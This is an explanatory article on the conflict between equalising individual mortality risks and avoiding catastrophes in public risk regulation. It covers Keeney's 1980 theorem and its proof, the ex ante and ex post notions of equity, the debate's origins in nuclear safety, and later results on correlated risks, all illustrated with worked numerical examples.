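# Equal individual risk and catastrophe aversion in public risk

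## What do equal individual risk and catastrophe aversion mean?

Equal individual risk and catastrophe aversion are two aims a government or regulator may have when managing a hazard that could kill members of the public. A planner who wants equal individual risk tries to give people similar chances of dying. A planner who is averse to catastrophe prefers to avoid accidents that kill many people at once, even if this doesn't reduce the expected number of deaths. In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved that the two aims conflict if individual risks are independent and only the number of deaths counts. Decision analysts, economists and philosophers have debated the conflict since then, and their terminology has not always been consistent.

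### Four prospects for two people

An example with two people, Ann and Bob, can introduce nearly every term in the debate. They may face any of four prospects, where a prospect describes what could happen to each person and with what probability. With a named victim, Ann dies for certain and Bob lives. With a coin-toss victim, a fair coin decides which of them dies. With independent risks, each has a one-half chance of dying, independently of the other. With a shared fate, a fair coin decides whether both die or both live. Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* uses all four to show that equality and the avoidance of catastrophe don't always go together.

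| Prospect | Ann's risk | Bob's risk | Chance that both die | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named victim | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin-toss victim | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Independent risks | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Shared fate | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The expected number of deaths is Ann's risk plus Bob's, however the two risks are correlated, so it is 1 in every row. A planner who looks only at expected deaths has no reason to prefer any of the four. This matters in practice because, as Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) observe in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, expected deaths are perhaps the most common measure of social risk. They add that the measure reflects neither a wish to avoid large accidents nor a concern about who bears the risk.

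For equal individual risk, only the columns with Ann's and Bob's risks matter, so the named victim is the worst prospect and the other three are equally good. For catastrophe aversion, only the chance that both die matters, so the named victim and the coin-toss victim are equally good, independent risks are worse, and the shared fate is worst.

*Shared destinies and the measurement of social risk equity* (Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli, 2009) gives two larger cases, each isolating one feature. In the first, a hurricane may destroy either of two cities with fifty inhabitants each, and the government can spend its emergency budget on one city or divide it between them. The chance that exactly fifty people die is the same either way. But spending everything on one city eliminates its residents' risk and doubles the risk to the other city's residents, compared with dividing the money. In the second,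 four passengers are on a sinking boat with a lifeboat built for two. The skipper can draw lots, so that two passengers die for certain, or let all four board, with a one-half chance that the lifeboat sinks and everyone dies. Each passenger's risk is one half either way, and only the spread of the death toll differs.

### Individual risk and equalising transfers

Individual risk is the probability that a given person dies from the hazard. Risk equity is a preference for making individual risks more equal while the expected number of deaths stays the same. Stefánsson points out that "fatality" in these definitions can stand for the loss of any good, and the arithmetic does not change.

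Economists use the Pigou-Dalton transfer, borrowed from the study of income, to define when one set of risks is more equal than another. An equalising transfer of risk shifts some probability of death from a more exposed person to a less exposed one without reversing their order. If Ann's risk is p₁ and Bob's is a smaller p₂, the transfer lowers hers to p₁ − δ and raises his to p₂ + δ, where δ is at most half the gap between p₁ and p₂. If Ann is the named victim, with a risk of 1 while Bob's is 0, a transfer of 1/4 gives her a risk of 3/4 and him a risk of 1/4. A transfer of 1/2 makes their risks equal, and a larger one would make Bob the more exposed of the two.

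Some writers have objected to comparing mortality risk with income because people can't hand risk to one another as they can money. Bernard and colleagues answer that the definition requires only that different policies would leave the same two people with different risks, as with the hurricane budget.

An equalising transfer determines each person's resulting risk, but not how the two risks are related. Transferring a risk of 1/2 from the named victim to the other person can therefore produce any of the other three prospects.

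### When one death toll is more catastrophic than another

Catastrophe aversion requires a way to compare whole distributions of the number of deaths. In the case of the named victim, the toll is 1 for certain. Moving a probability of 1/4 from that outcome to no deaths, and another 1/4 to two deaths, gives the distribution under independent risks. The mean is still 1, but the toll is more spread out. Repeating the step gives the distribution under the shared fate. Statisticians call each such move a mean-preserving spread. A distribution of deaths is more catastrophic than another if it has the same mean and is more spread out in this sense.

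Catastrophe aversion is a preference for the less catastrophic of two distributions with the same expected number of deaths. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, call the opposite preference catastrophe acceptance, and indifference catastrophe neutrality. Each attitude corresponds to a shape of the utility function u(d), which gives the social value of an outcome based only on the number of deaths, d. A planner who maximises the average value of u is averse to catastrophe if u is concave, meaning that each further death reduces social value by more than the last. The planner accepts catastrophe if u is convex, meaning that each further death reduces social value by less than the last, and is neutral if every death reduces it by the same amount.

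The reason is visible in the algebra. Write q for the chance that both die. In the four prospects the chance that neither dies is also q, which leaves 1 − 2q for exactly one death, and the average utility is

u(1) + q × [u(0) − 2u(1) + u(2)].

The bracket is the loss of utility from the first death minus the loss from the second. If the second death lowers utility more than the first, as with the concave function −d², the bracket is negative and the planner wants q to be as small as possible. If it lowers utility less, as with the convex function −√d, the planner wants q to be as large as possible.

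| Prospect | Chances of 0, 1 and 2 deaths | Average of −d² | Average of −√d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named victim | 0, 1, 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Coin-toss victim | 0, 1, 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Independent risks | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | −1.5 | −0.85 |
| Shared fate | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | −2 | −0.71 |

Neither function distinguishes the named victim from the coin-toss victim. No function of the number of deaths could, because one person dies in both cases and u(d) doesn't depend on who died or how likely they were to die.

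With more than two people, a larger variance is not enough to make a distribution more catastrophic. Suppose one accident kills one person with probability 3/4 and five with probability 1/4, while another kills nobody, two or four people with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Both have a mean of two deaths, and the first has the larger variance. But the first always kills someone, so it is not a spread of the second, and catastrophe-averse planners may disagree about which is worse.

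"More catastrophic" is a technical comparison that applies to two deaths as readily as to two million. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is more catastrophic than one certain death. In Stefánsson's illustration, exactly one person dies on the roads each day, while the railway has a 1/155 chance each day of a crash that kills 155, so the railway is more catastrophic. The everyday and technical meanings can coincide even at a tiny scale. In another of his examples, Ann and Bob are the only two doctors in a remote village that could cope with losing one of them but not both. Rival definitions use a threshold of badness or a break with the normal course of events instead of comparing spreads.

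### Independence and correlation

Two risks are independent if learning that one person has died does not change the probability that the other dies. Otherwise they are dependent, and correlation measures the dependence between a pair of risks on a scale from −1 to 1. When each person has a risk of one half, the chance that both die is (1 + ρ)/4, where ρ is the correlation. The coin-toss victim has ρ = −1, since one person's death guarantees the other's survival. Independent risks have ρ = 0, and the shared fate has ρ = 1. In the degenerate case of the named victim, Ann is certain to die and Bob is certain to survive, so nothing varies and the two risks count as independent.

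Rheinberger and Treich illustrate the effect of dependence with the US President and Vice President, who do not fly together. If every flight had a one-in-a-hundred chance of crashing, sharing a plane would give a one-in-a-hundred chance that both die. Taking separate planes would lower that chance to one in ten thousand, but raise the chance that exactly one of them dies from zero to about one in fifty. Each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same in both arrangements, but a catastrophe-averse planner would choose separate planes because both are then less likely to die.

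The same contrast exists in larger groups. *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (Hammerton et al., 1982) compares the certain death of one as yet unidentified person out of N with an independent 1/N risk of death for each person. With a hundred people, the independent risks produce no deaths about 37 per cent of the time, one death 37 per cent, and two or more deaths 26 per cent. In these larger groups, the correlations between pairs of people's risks no longer fully determine the distribution of deaths, which also depends on how the risks of three or more people combine.

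### Ex ante, ex post, and two meanings of "ex post equity"

A prospect can be judged ex ante, by the chances people have before the risk is resolved, or ex post, by what will have happened to them afterwards. Bovens (2014), in *Evaluating risky prospects*, illustrates the distinction with a grid that has a row for each person and a column for each state of the world, meaning each way the chance event could turn out. When a coin toss picks the victim, Ann's row reads "dies, lives" and Bob's reads "lives, dies". When they share the same fate, both rows read "dies, lives".

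An ex ante evaluation values each person's chances, shown in the rows, and then combines the results. Each row in both grids contains one death and one survival with equal probability, so the two prospects get the same value. An ex post evaluation values each state, shown in the columns, and then averages over the states. Here the prospects differ, because one has a single death in each column and the other has both deaths in the same column. Bovens finds the name "ex post" somewhat ill chosen, since the planner makes this evaluation before the event too.

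A planner may dislike the shared fate because one of its columns is a disaster compared with the other. The planner may dislike the coin-toss victim for a different reason, which is that within each column one person lives while the other dies. Bovens suggests that the first worry may matter more when the worst outcome is death, and the second when it is something like ruinous medical bills.

Both concerns have been called ex post equity. Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, distinguished the equity of the process that leads to deaths from the "ex post risk equity" of the deaths themselves. Gajdos and colleagues report that Keeney and Winkler, like Sarin in the same year, built ex post equity into their measure of the number of fatalities. Some of this literature used the phrase to mean a narrow spread in the death toll, and in that sense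 the shared fate is the least equitable of the four prospects. Rheinberger and Treich liken their definition of catastrophe risk to the ex post risk equity of Fishburn and Sarin (1991), in *Dispersive Equity and Social Risk*, and restate Keeney's theorem as a conflict between ex ante and ex post risk equity.

Later welfare economists use "equity" to mean that people end up equally well off. In that sense the shared fate is the most equitable prospect, because Ann and Bob always fare alike. In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2009) describes ex-post egalitarianism as valuing each final distribution of well-being with a formula that penalises inequality, then averaging those values over states. On this view, the fairness of a lottery adds no value. Fleurbaey discusses an old example in which a planner either gives a prize to Ann or tosses a coin for it. An ex-post egalitarian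 is indifferent, because in both cases one person ends up with the prize and the other with nothing.

Rheinberger and Treich use both senses in one paper, where they also write that a planner who dislikes ex post inequity will typically choose the shared fate. With two people, the senses rank the options in opposite orders. The chance that Ann and Bob end up differently is 1 for the named victim and the coin-toss victim, 1/2 for independent risks and 0 for the shared fate, so a planner who wants equal outcomes ranks the shared fate first and a catastrophe-averse planner ranks it last. It is safer to use the separate terms "catastrophe aversion" and "equal outcomes".

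### Origins in nuclear safety

The question grew out of arguments about nuclear power in the 1960s and 1970s. Cars kill people a few at a time, across the year and the country, while a major reactor accident could kill many in one place. Lathrop (1981), in *Evaluating Technological Risk*, called this the "bunching" of deaths and thought it very important to how society views a risk. Nuclear engineers had begun to argue that the public put up with everyday hazards but feared large accidents out of proportion to their expected toll. Rheinberger and Treich connect this argument with Starr's 1969 work on the relation between the size and frequency of fatal accidents. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly observed that people seemed to accept many small accidents more readily than rare severe ones, even when the small ones did more harm in total. The commission's Reactor Safety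 Study of that year accordingly described the risk of a reactor by a curve showing how often accidents would exceed each number of deaths, which includes information about spread that a single expected figure leaves out.

Power plants also raised the question of who bears the risk. In a companion paper, *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk* (1980), Keeney started from the fact that a large project often endangers a small group while a different group receives the benefits. Concerns about equity and catastrophe could arise over the same site. Lathrop describes the search for a liquefied natural gas terminal site in California, where consultants judged a terminal at Oxnard to be very safe but estimated that the worst credible accident could cause up to 70,000 deaths. The political process centered on that number, despite its extremely low probability, and resulted in a requirement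 for a site away from any city. A remote site lowers the largest possible death toll but leaves the remaining danger with the few people who live nearby.

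## What did Keeney prove?

Keeney's theorem concerns a planner who judges a hazard only by the number of deaths it may cause. Suppose that people's risks are independent and that the planner always prefers more equal individual risks when the expected number of deaths stays the same. *Equity and Public Risk* shows that the planner's utility function over deaths must then be risk prone, or convex. Such a planner is catastrophe accepting, and so cannot be catastrophe averse, because they would rather face a gamble over the number of deaths than suffer its average for certain.

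### The proof for two people

Let Ann's risk be p₁ and Bob's p₂. The sum p₁ + p₂ counts the case in which both die twice, so the chance of exactly one death is p₁ + p₂ − 2 × P(both die). That leaves a chance of 1 − p₁ − p₂ + P(both die) that nobody dies. Multiplying each chance by the utility of its outcome and collecting terms gives

expected utility = u(0) + (p₁ + p₂) × [u(1) − u(0)] + P(both die) × [u(0) − 2u(1) + u(2)].

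Bernard and colleagues use the same identity for dependent risks. An equalising transfer leaves p₁ + p₂ unchanged, so it can change only the last term. As before, the bracket in that term is the difference between the utility losses from the first and second deaths, which is positive for a convex function and negative for a concave one.

If the risks are independent, P(both die) is p₁p₂. Moving an amount δ of risk from Ann, who has more, to Bob changes the product to

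(p₁ − δ)(p₂ + δ) = p₁p₂ + δ(p₁ − p₂ − δ).

Since δ is at most half the gap between p₁ and p₂, the added term is positive, so the chance that both die rises. Suppose Ann's risk is 1/2, Bob's is 1/4, and the risks are independent. Both die with probability 8/64. If the planner equalises their risks at 3/8 each, keeping them independent, that probability rises to 9/64. The chance that neither dies also rises, from 24/64 to 25/64, while the chance of exactly one death falls from 32/64 to 30/64.

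Equalising independent risks therefore raises the chance that Ann and Bob both survive, but it raises the chance that both die by the same amount. A planner who favours this change must think that going from no deaths to one is worse than going from one to two, which means the bracket is positive. A planner for whom the bracket is negative will oppose every equalising transfer between independent risks, however unfair the original distribution.

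If the bracket is zero, the planner is indifferent. This is true of anyone who only minimises expected deaths, which is why Keeney could say that common indicators such as expected fatalities and average risk per person do not promote equity.

### More than two people

The argument for a larger group holds everyone else's fate fixed. Suppose the planner moves risk from Ann to Bob in a population of N people, and let m be the number of deaths among the others. For any given m, the two-person identity applies with u(m), u(m + 1) and u(m + 2) in place of u(0), u(1) and u(2). Because the risks are independent, the transfer has no effect on the probabilities of the different values of m. The change in expected utility is therefore the increase in P(both die), multiplied by the average over m of

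u(m) − 2u(m + 1) + u(m + 2).

If u is convex, this expression is positive for every m, so every equalising transfer is an improvement. Keeney proved the converse, that u must be convex if the planner favours equalising transfers. If m of the other people are certain to die and the rest are certain to live, only the expression's value at that m matters, and it must be positive if the planner favours the transfer. Repeating this for each m from 0 to N − 2 shows that u is convex throughout. The conclusion covers the whole function only if the planner favours equalising transfers in all of these situations, including the artificial ones.

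Transfers between pairs of people are enough to cover all comparisons of equality. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (Blanchet, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a modern version of the proof. If one set of risks is more equal than another with the same total, a finite number of equalising transfers, perhaps with some people swapping risks, turns the less equal set into the more equal one. If the risks are independent, each transfer makes the death toll more catastrophic, and the swaps don't affect it.

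Linnerooth (1982), in *Murdering Statistical Lives*, applied Keeney's question to a planned power plant. Its pollution would impose a small risk on many local residents, and the work would impose a larger risk on a few employees. The budget would pay for cleaner air or a safer workplace, but not both. In a simplified version, a planner can remove one of two hazards, each threatening a group of ten people. One gives two people a 0.10 risk of death, and the other gives four people a 0.05 risk, with all risks independent. Both hazards cause 0.2 expected deaths. A planner who favours equality would remove the hazard to the two more exposed people. But the chance of two or more deaths is 1.0 per cent when two people are exposed and 1.4 per cent when four are, so a catastrophe-averse planner would remove the hazard to the four.

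The preference for equality is easy to see with the convex utility function u(d) = cᵈ − 1, where c is between 0 and 1. If risks are independent, the average of cᵈ is a product with one factor for each person, and each factor is 1 − (1 − c) times that person's risk. The sum of these factors depends only on the expected number of deaths, and a product of positive numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are all equal. As c approaches zero, the planner comes to care only about the chance that nobody dies. Keeney's companion paper, *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk*, looked for utility functions consistent with basic attitudes towards risk equity.

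### The same inequality in statistics

Statisticians had known the mathematics for some time, though they wrote about successes in independent trials instead of deaths. In *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials*, Hoeffding (1956) showed that, for a fixed expected number of successes, the average of a strictly convex function of the total is greatest when every trial has the same probability of success, and only then.

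Karlin and Novikoff (1963), in *Generalized Convex Inequalities*, extended the result to partial equalisation, in which the probabilities move closer together but don't all become the same. They also reduced the proof to changing two probabilities at a time. Their result is in effect the inequality behind Keeney's theorem, which came 17 years later. Keeney added the interpretation of the inequality as a conflict between a planner's wish to share risk equally and the wish to avoid catastrophes.

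Gleser (1975) showed that equalising the probabilities raises, or at least does not lower, both the chance that the death toll falls below the mean by about two deaths or more and the chance that it exceeds the mean by that much.

More equal independent risks are only one way to make the distribution of deaths more catastrophic, so a more catastrophic distribution does not imply more equal risks. In an example from Blanchet and colleagues, three people face independent risks of either 1/2, 1/2 and 0 or 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. Neither set is more equal than the other, because the highest risk is lower in the first but the lowest risk is higher in the second. Yet the second has a more catastrophic distribution of deaths, including a 3/125 chance that all three die, which is impossible in the first. A strictly convex function gives a higher expected value to a more spread-out death toll, so every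 planner with such a function will prefer the second set, although no series of equalising transfers leads to it from the first.

### From equal risks to correlated deaths

The theorem compares only sets of independent risks. The preference for correlated deaths is a corollary because the two-person identity holds for any kind of dependence, with the same bracketed term multiplying P(both die). If the planner prefers equality, that term is positive, so the planner wants P(both die) to be as large as possible even when nobody's individual risk changes.

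The corollary can matter far more than the equality that led to it. Suppose Ann has a 2 per cent risk of dying and Bob has none. Giving each an independent 1 per cent risk instead raises the chance that both die from zero to 1 in 10,000. If those risks are then replaced by a single event with a 1 per cent chance of killing both, the chance that both die rises to 100 in 10,000. The planner gains 99 times as much from the second change as from the first, although only the first made the risks more equal.

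Such a planner would even give up equality to get more correlation. Suppose Ann's risk is 1.5 per cent, Bob's is 0.5 per cent, and Ann dies in every event that kills Bob. The probability that both die is then 0.5 per cent, fifty times as high as with equal, independent risks of 1 per cent. The expected number of deaths is the same, so every planner with a strictly convex function prefers the unequal arrangement.

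In Keeney's theorem, the taste for correlated deaths arises when the planner has to express a preference for equal risk through a function of the number of deaths. Equal risk does not force that taste by itself. If a coin toss decides whether Ann or Bob dies, they have equal risks, and they cannot both die. A planner who cared only about making individual risks equal would have no reason to prefer that they live or die together.

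The corollary is also what creates the conflict with catastrophe aversion as Keeney defined it. Rheinberger and Treich point out that Keeney's definition compared only hazards that kill either nobody or one fixed number of people. If such a hazard has a chance r of killing d people, its expected utility is

u(0) + rd × [u(d) − u(0)]/d.

The hazards being compared have the same expected number of deaths, rd, so their ranking depends on the loss of utility per death. If the utility function is strictly convex, this loss gets smaller as accidents get larger. The planner therefore always prefers a rare large accident to a common small one, which contradicts even this narrower form of catastrophe aversion.

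### One expected death among 100 people

An example with a larger group shows how much the theorem and the corollary can differ. A hundred people face a hazard with one expected death. One named person may be certain to die, the planner may draw one victim by lot, each person may face an independent 1 per cent risk, or there may be a 1 per cent chance that all 100 die together. The table gives the value of each prospect under the convex function −√d and the concave function −d².

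| Prospect | Individual risks | Chance of two or more deaths | Average of −√d | Average of −d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named victim | 100% for one person, 0 for the rest | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Victim drawn by lot | 1% each | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Independent risks | 1% each | 26.4% | −0.77 | −1.99 |
| Shared fate | 1% each | 1% | −0.10 | −100 |

Keeney's theorem covers the step from the named victim to independent risks. That step makes the death toll more catastrophic in the technical sense, but not by much. The standard deviation of the toll, a common measure of its spread, rises from zero to about one death. The probability that ten or more people die is less than one in ten million. By another of Hoeffding's theorems, no set of independent risks with one expected death gives more than a 26.4 per cent chance of two or more deaths. As long as the risks in this group are independent, equality can't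 produce anything that most people would call a catastrophe.

Under the shared fate, the standard deviation is about ten deaths. Two or more deaths are less likely than with independent risks, but if anyone dies, all 100 people do. The planner with the function −√d ranks this far above the other three prospects. A chance x that all 100 die has the value −10x, which equals the value of the independent risks when x is about 7.7 per cent. The planner would therefore accept any smaller chance of losing the whole group in place of the independent risks, even though a chance just below 7.7 per cent makes the expected number of deaths nearly eight times as high.

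These figures depend on the function, and −√d is strongly convex. The function −d^0.9 is much closer to a straight line and gives an acceptable chance of about 1.5 per cent, or one and a half expected deaths instead of one. Concave functions can be extreme in the opposite direction. For the planner with −d², a 1 per cent chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of ten people.

The two rows with a certain death have the same values, which affects how to read a well-known restatement of Keeney's argument. It compares one certain, unidentified death with independent risks of 1/N. If everyone is equally likely to be the victim, each person's risk is 1/N in both cases. The independent risks are therefore no more equal, although Hammerton and colleagues say that a preference for equity favours them and catastrophe aversion favours the certain death. Keeney's planner prefers the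 independent risks because the function is convex, whether or not they make risk more equal.

### What the proof assumes

The proof relies on three assumptions:

1. Individual risks are independent, both before and after the planner changes them.
2. The planner maximises expected utility, so the value of a prospect is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
3. The value of an outcome depends only on how many people die.

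Keeney also compared prospects with other things equal, including the benefits people receive. The theorem therefore does not cover cases in which those who bear a risk also gain the most from it, but this restriction is not a step in the proof.

The third assumption excludes information that anyone concerned with equality would want. In the hurricane example of Gajdos and colleagues, dividing the budget between the two cities gives everyone the same risk but doesn't change the probability of any given number of deaths, so a government that considers only the number of deaths has no reason to divide it.

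Keeney's planner is likewise indifferent between the named victim and the coin-toss victim, even though the coin toss turns the most unequal risks possible into equal ones. *Measuring Equity in Public Risk* (Sarin, 1983) credits this objection to the philosopher John Broome and adds that most people will find the coin toss fairer.

The objection becomes stronger if the move from the named victim to independent risks is split into two steps. With the function −√d, replacing the named victim with a coin toss fully equalizes the risks but leaves the value at −1. Replacing the coin toss with independent risks then raises the value to −0.85 without changing anyone's risk. The function therefore ranks independent risks above a named victim, as someone who values equality would, but only because of the second step, which does not make the risks any more equal.

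In *Equity in Risk Bearing*, Broome (1982) concluded that utility functions of this kind are incompatible with valuing fairness and lead to an invalid conclusion about risk proneness. His objection doesn't affect Keeney's mathematics. If a planner satisfies the three assumptions and prefers more equal risks, the function must be convex. But this doesn't show that people who value equal chances for their own sake like large accidents. They may have preferences that no function of the number of deaths can represent.

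Dropping the third assumption alone does not solve the problem. Suppose the planner's utility can depend on who dies, but Ann's death and Bob's death are equally bad. The coin toss leads to one or the other, so its expected utility is the average of two equal numbers, and it is no better than the certain death of either. Sarin traces the general point to the economist Peter Diamond, who argued in 1967 that a concern for fair chances violates the "sure-thing" property of expected utility. Under this property, replacing one outcome of a lottery with an equally good one should not change the lottery's value. A planner who prefers the coin toss must therefore value equal chances directly, as well as the outcomes.

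The proof uses independence only once, to replace P(both die) with p₁p₂. Without independence, an equalising transfer can raise the chance that both die, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how the correlation changes. For example, the chance stays at zero when a named victim is replaced by one chosen by coin toss. Independence is also the least realistic of the three assumptions for the hazards that prompted the debate. Bernard and colleagues argue that hurricanes, terrorist attacks and large industrial accidents expose many people to the same event, so the risks are usually dependent.

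## Does the conflict remain when risks are correlated?

The conflict remains when risks are correlated, unless making them more equal also lowers their correlation enough. Bernard and colleagues calculated the reduction needed for two people and showed why fewer general conclusions hold for larger groups.

### Two people whose risks stay the same

Suppose Ann's risk is p₁ and Bob's is p₂, and only the dependence between them changes. Bernard and colleagues prove that four statements are then equivalent:

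- The chance that both die is higher.
- The correlation is higher.
- The distribution of deaths is more catastrophic.
- The variance of the number of deaths is larger.

The proof is short. Count a death as 1 and a survival as 0, and write s₁ and s₂ for the standard deviations of Ann's and Bob's outcomes, so that s₁ = √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and likewise for Bob. By the definition of correlation,

P(both die) = p₁p₂ + ρs₁s₂,

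and the variance of the number of deaths is

s₁² + s₂² + 2ρs₁s₂.

Only the correlation ρ can change in these two formulas, so the chance of a joint death and the variance rise exactly when ρ does. Keeney's identity shows that a higher chance of a joint death is "more catastrophic" when the individual risks are fixed, meaning that it is never better for a catastrophe-averse planner.

Two people's individual risks of death, p₁ and p₂, limit how correlated their deaths can be. The chance that both die can't exceed the smaller risk, and it can't fall below zero or p₁ + p₂ − 1. If Ann's risk is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/4, the chance that both die is between 0 and 1/4, so the correlation is between about −0.58 and 0.58. The full range from −1 to 1 is possible only if both risks are 1/2.

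Two small risks can be only slightly negatively correlated. *Bernoulli Correlations and Cut Polytopes* (Huber and Marić, 2017) explains that when two people face the same risk p, and p is at most one half, the lowest possible correlation is −p/(1 − p). If Ann and Bob each have a 1 per cent risk of death, the correlation can be as high as 1 but no lower than about −0.01, and at that lower limit they never die together.

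### The critical correlation

Now let the planner transfer an amount δ of risk from Ann, who has more, to Bob. The correlation may change too, from ρ to ρ′. The expected number of deaths stays the same, so the distribution becomes more catastrophic exactly if the chance that both die goes up. Setting the new chance equal to the old one and solving for the correlation gives the critical value

ρ* = [ρs₁s₂ − δ(p₁ − p₂ − δ)] / (s₁′s₂′),

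where s₁′ and s₂′ are the standard deviations after the transfer. If ρ′ is above ρ*, the distribution of deaths is more catastrophic than before. If ρ′ is below ρ*, it is less catastrophic. The term δ(p₁ − p₂ − δ) is the same one that drove Keeney's proof.

Bernard and colleagues illustrate this with eight equally likely states of the world. Ann dies in four of them and Bob in two. They die together in one, which makes their risks of 1/2 and 1/4 independent. A transfer of 1/8 gives each of them a risk of 3/8, and the critical correlation is

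ρ* = −(1/8 × 1/8) / (15/64) = −1/15.

The table shows the original arrangement and four ways of equalising the risks. The row for equal, independent risks is Keeney's case, which needs more than eight states.

| Arrangement | Correlation | Chances of 0, 1 and 2 deaths | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original risks, 1/2 and 1/4 | 0 | 3/8, 4/8, 1/8 | – |
| Equal risks, never die together | −0.6 | 2/8, 6/8, 0 | Less catastrophic |
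| Equal risks, die together in one state | −1/15 | 3/8, 4/8, 1/8 | Same distribution |
| Equal risks, independent | 0 | 25/64, 30/64, 9/64 | More catastrophic |
| Equal risks, always die together | 1 | 5/8, 0, 3/8 | More catastrophic |

The most instructive row, with a correlation of −1/15, differs from the original in only one of the eight states, where Bob dies and Ann lives instead of the reverse. This moves 1/8 of risk from Ann to Bob but leaves the number of deaths in each state unchanged, so a planner who looks only at that number can't tell the two arrangements apart.

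A swap of this kind is available for every equalising transfer. The probability that Ann dies and Bob survives is at least p₁ − p₂, which is at least 2δ, so there is always enough probability to reassign. Equal risk by itself therefore never forces a wider spread of deaths. Whether the spread widens or narrows depends on how the planner equalises the risks.

Keeney's conflict persists if the correlation between the risks stays the same or rises when they are equalised. His theorem covers the case in which the correlation is zero before and after. The conflict also persists if the equalised risks are as highly correlated as possible, whatever the correlation was before. If the chance of a joint death was already as low as the risks allow, no transfer of risk can reduce it. In the case of the named victim, for example, a coin toss equalises the risks without raising the chance of a joint death,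 but that chance was already zero.

How far the correlation has to fall also depends on its starting value. Bernard and colleagues plot four cases in which Ann's risk is 0.8 and Bob's is 0.3. If the planner equalises these risks fully, at 0.55 each, the formula gives these thresholds.

| Correlation before | Chance that both die before | Critical correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| −0.76 (lowest possible) | 10% | −0.82 (lowest possible) |
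| −0.5 | 14.8% | −0.62 |
| 0 | 24% | −0.25 |
| 0.33 (highest possible) | 30% | −0.01 |

With other risks the threshold can be well above zero. Suppose again that Ann's risk is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/4, but Ann dies whenever Bob does. Both then die with probability 1/4. If the planner equalises the risks at 3/8, the critical correlation is 7/15, so equal, independent risks would be less catastrophic than the original ones. A policy can therefore equalise risks and make catastrophe less likely, even when no one's death makes another's less likely, if it greatly reduces the correlation between deaths. This possibility is easy to miss in Keeney's setting, because risks that start out independent can only become less correlated by becoming negatively correlated.

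### A lottery with exactly one victim

The clearest way to avoid the conflict is a lottery that picks one victim out of N people, because everyone faces the same risk and the death toll is always one.

In a group of three, each pair in this lottery has a correlation of −1/2, so Bernard and colleagues go too far in saying that if one risk is negatively correlated with two others, those two must be positively correlated. All three pairs can be negatively correlated, though not strongly. Huber and Marić note, for example, that three risks, each with probability one half, can't all have pairwise correlations of −0.4.

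The limit gets tighter as the group grows. With a hundred people, the lottery gives each pair a correlation of only −1/99, but together the correlations across all 4,950 pairs remove all the variance. If the hundred people had independent risks of 1 per cent, the variance would be 0.99. A correlation of +1/99 in every pair would double it, and a correlation of 1 would raise it to 99.

Compared with independence, negative correlation can reduce the variance by about one, while positive correlation can increase it by 98. When many people each face a small risk, a planner who wants to avoid large accidents can therefore achieve far more by removing positive correlation than by creating negative correlation.

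The lottery can't always rule out joint deaths. Among three or more people who each might die or survive, it can ensure that at most one dies only if their risks add up to one or less. *Pairwise counter-monotonicity* (Lauzier, Lin and Wang, 2023) traces this condition to a 1972 result and describes such mutual exclusivity as the safest form of dependence for the total loss. In the opposite case, the chances of survival add up to one or less and no two people survive together. In a town of a million where everyone has a one-in-100,000 risk, ten people die on average, so the lottery can't limit deaths to one. It could still remove the variation in the number of deaths by always picking exactly ten victims.

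### More than two people

The same idea works for unequal risks and for expected death tolls that aren't whole numbers. Bernard and colleagues show that the least catastrophic distribution confines the death toll to two adjacent numbers, or to a single number if the expected toll is whole. One can picture their construction as a circle with a circumference of one. Each person's risk is an arc on the circle, and the arcs lie end to end, going round again if necessary. A point on the circle is chosen at random, and everyone whose arc covers it dies. Each person's chance of dying is then the length of their arc, and the number of arcs covering any two points differs by at most one.

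Suppose three people face risks of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2. If their risks are correlated so that the death toll varies as little as possible, one person dies with probability 3/4 and two die with probability 1/4. At the opposite extreme, the risks are nested. People with equal risks die together, and a person with a lower risk dies only if everyone with a higher risk does. In that case, there are no deaths with probability 1/2, two with probability 1/4, and three with probability 1/4. The expected toll is 1.25 in both cases, but the variance is 3/16 in the first and 27/16 in the second.

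Since the circle works for any set of risks, the least catastrophic distribution of the number of deaths depends only on the expected number. A planner who could fully control how the risks depend on each other could therefore give everyone equal risk and also keep the spread in the number of deaths as narrow as possible.

Between the extremes, the four statements that are equivalent for two people are no longer equivalent. For instance, a higher chance that everyone dies no longer necessarily makes a distribution more catastrophic. Bernard and colleagues compare two hazards for three people, each killing 1.8 people on average. One hazard kills one person with probability 3/5 and all three with probability 2/5. The other kills nobody with probability 1/5, two people with probability 3/5 and all three with probability 1/5. The first hazard has twice the chance of killing everyone but half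 the chance of killing two or more, so catastrophe-averse planners can reasonably disagree about which is worse.

The conflict can also disappear when each pair of risks is uncorrelated. In another of their examples, Ann, Bob and Carol have risks of 3/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and each pair is uncorrelated. A transfer of 1/4 from Ann to Bob gives all three a risk of 1/2, and each pair is still uncorrelated. The variance rises from 5/8 to 6/8, as Keeney's theorem might lead one to expect, but the chance that all three die falls from 1/8 to zero. A planner who cares only about avoiding the loss of all three has a concave utility function and prefers the equal risks.

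Two fair coins can reproduce the equal arrangement. Ann dies if the first coin lands heads, Bob dies if the second lands heads, and Carol dies if the coins differ. Two people die in three of the four outcomes, and nobody dies when both coins land tails. Neither Ann's fate nor Bob's alone gives any information about Carol's, but together they determine it. The pairwise correlations are all zero, so they don't show this dependence.

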